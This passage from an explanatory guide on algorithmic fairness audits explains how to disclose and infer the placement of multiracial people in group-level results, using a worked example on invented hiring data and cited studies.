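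Finally, the report should list everyone for whom it gives no result: people the evaluator excluded, groups too small to report, people who did not answer and groups with no members in the data. Gosciak and colleagues disclosed leaving out about 900,000 patients who had never reported a race or whose entries their software could not interpret. Some of those uninterpretable entries may have described several races. People in an "Unknown" category may also be treated differently from everyone else. Abdu and colleagues quote one study in which the largest racial difference was between "Unknown" and the other categories, but the researchers set this aside because "Unknown" was not a socially meaningful group.

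### A model disclosure

For the invented hiring data, a full disclosure could read as follows:

> The application form asked applicants to mark every race that described them, and all 8,000 answered. The tool selected 3,000 of 6,000 applicants who marked only White, 410 of 1,000 who marked only Black, 250 of 500 who marked only Asian, 60 of 200 who marked Black and White, and 180 of 300 who marked Asian and White. Before seeing the tool's decisions, the auditor chose to count applicants in every group they marked, because the cause of any disparity was unknown. Under this rule, the tool selected 39.2 percent of Black applicants and 53.8 percent of Asian applicants, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule, but it would be 0.82, a pass, if the auditor excluded multiracial applicants, put them in one mixed group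 or counted them as White. It would be 0.68 if each combination were a separate group. Black–White applicants had the lowest selection rate of any combination, at 30 percent, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. No applicant was Hispanic, American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, so the audit has no results for these groups.

The paragraph gives the unfavourable result first and also reports the favourable ones. A reader who disagrees with the auditor's rule has all the numbers needed to apply a different one.

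Researchers with less space could put the counts in an appendix and keep one sentence in the main text, such as "Five hundred applicants marked two races, and we counted them in both groups." Researchers using COMPAS could write, "Each defendant has one recorded race, and we do not know how officials recorded multiracial defendants."

### Reading someone else's evaluation

If an evaluation does not mention multiracial people, a reader can often infer the placement rule by adding up the group sizes. The table shows how this would work for the 8,000 applicants.

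| Sum of the published groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 7,500 | The evaluator dropped multiracial applicants |
| 8,000, with a mixed group | The evaluator used a single mixed category or combination groups |
| 8,000, without a mixed group | The evaluator folded multiracial applicants into other groups, or the form allowed only one answer |
| 8,500 | The evaluator counted applicants in every group they marked |

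These clues are not conclusive. A total below 100 percent may also mean that some people did not give their race, and a total above 100 percent may come from Hispanic ethnicity rather than multiple races. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, the racial and ethnic shares add up to about 108.6 percent because the researchers counted Hispanic patients both as Hispanic and under their race. Multiracial patients do not contribute to the excess, since they have their own category. The categories other than Hispanic add up to 97.7 percent, which suggests that some patients had a recorded ethnicity but no race.

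Readers should also check whether the categories change between tables. Abdu and colleagues describe a paper that began with seven categories, including "Mixed" and "Other". A second analysis had no Asian or Hispanic category, and a third compared only Black and White people. The authors did not say whether they had moved Asian and Hispanic people into "Other" or dropped them, or why the categories changed. A reader therefore cannot tell whether "Other" refers to the same people in the first two analyses.

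An unexplained "Other" is a warning sign, even in a single table, because it may contain multiracial people, people whose race was not on the form, people who declined to answer, or all of them. A short note on who is included helps. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) explains under a table of survey responses that "Mixed/Other" includes people who marked several categories as well as Middle Eastern and North African respondents. Readers still cannot separate the two groups, but they know not to treat the results as findings about multiracial people.

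Even a clear label such as "multiracial" needs a definition where readers will see it. Van der Linden and colleagues explained their misleading "multi-race" baseline for AI-generated workers in an appendix, which many readers may skip.

If the placement rule remains unclear, readers can estimate how much it could matter. Adding multiracial people to a group can change the group's selection rate by at most their share of the merged group. For the veterans described earlier, that is about 1 percentage point for African Americans and about 35 points for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Readers could not rely on the published rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives without knowing the rule.
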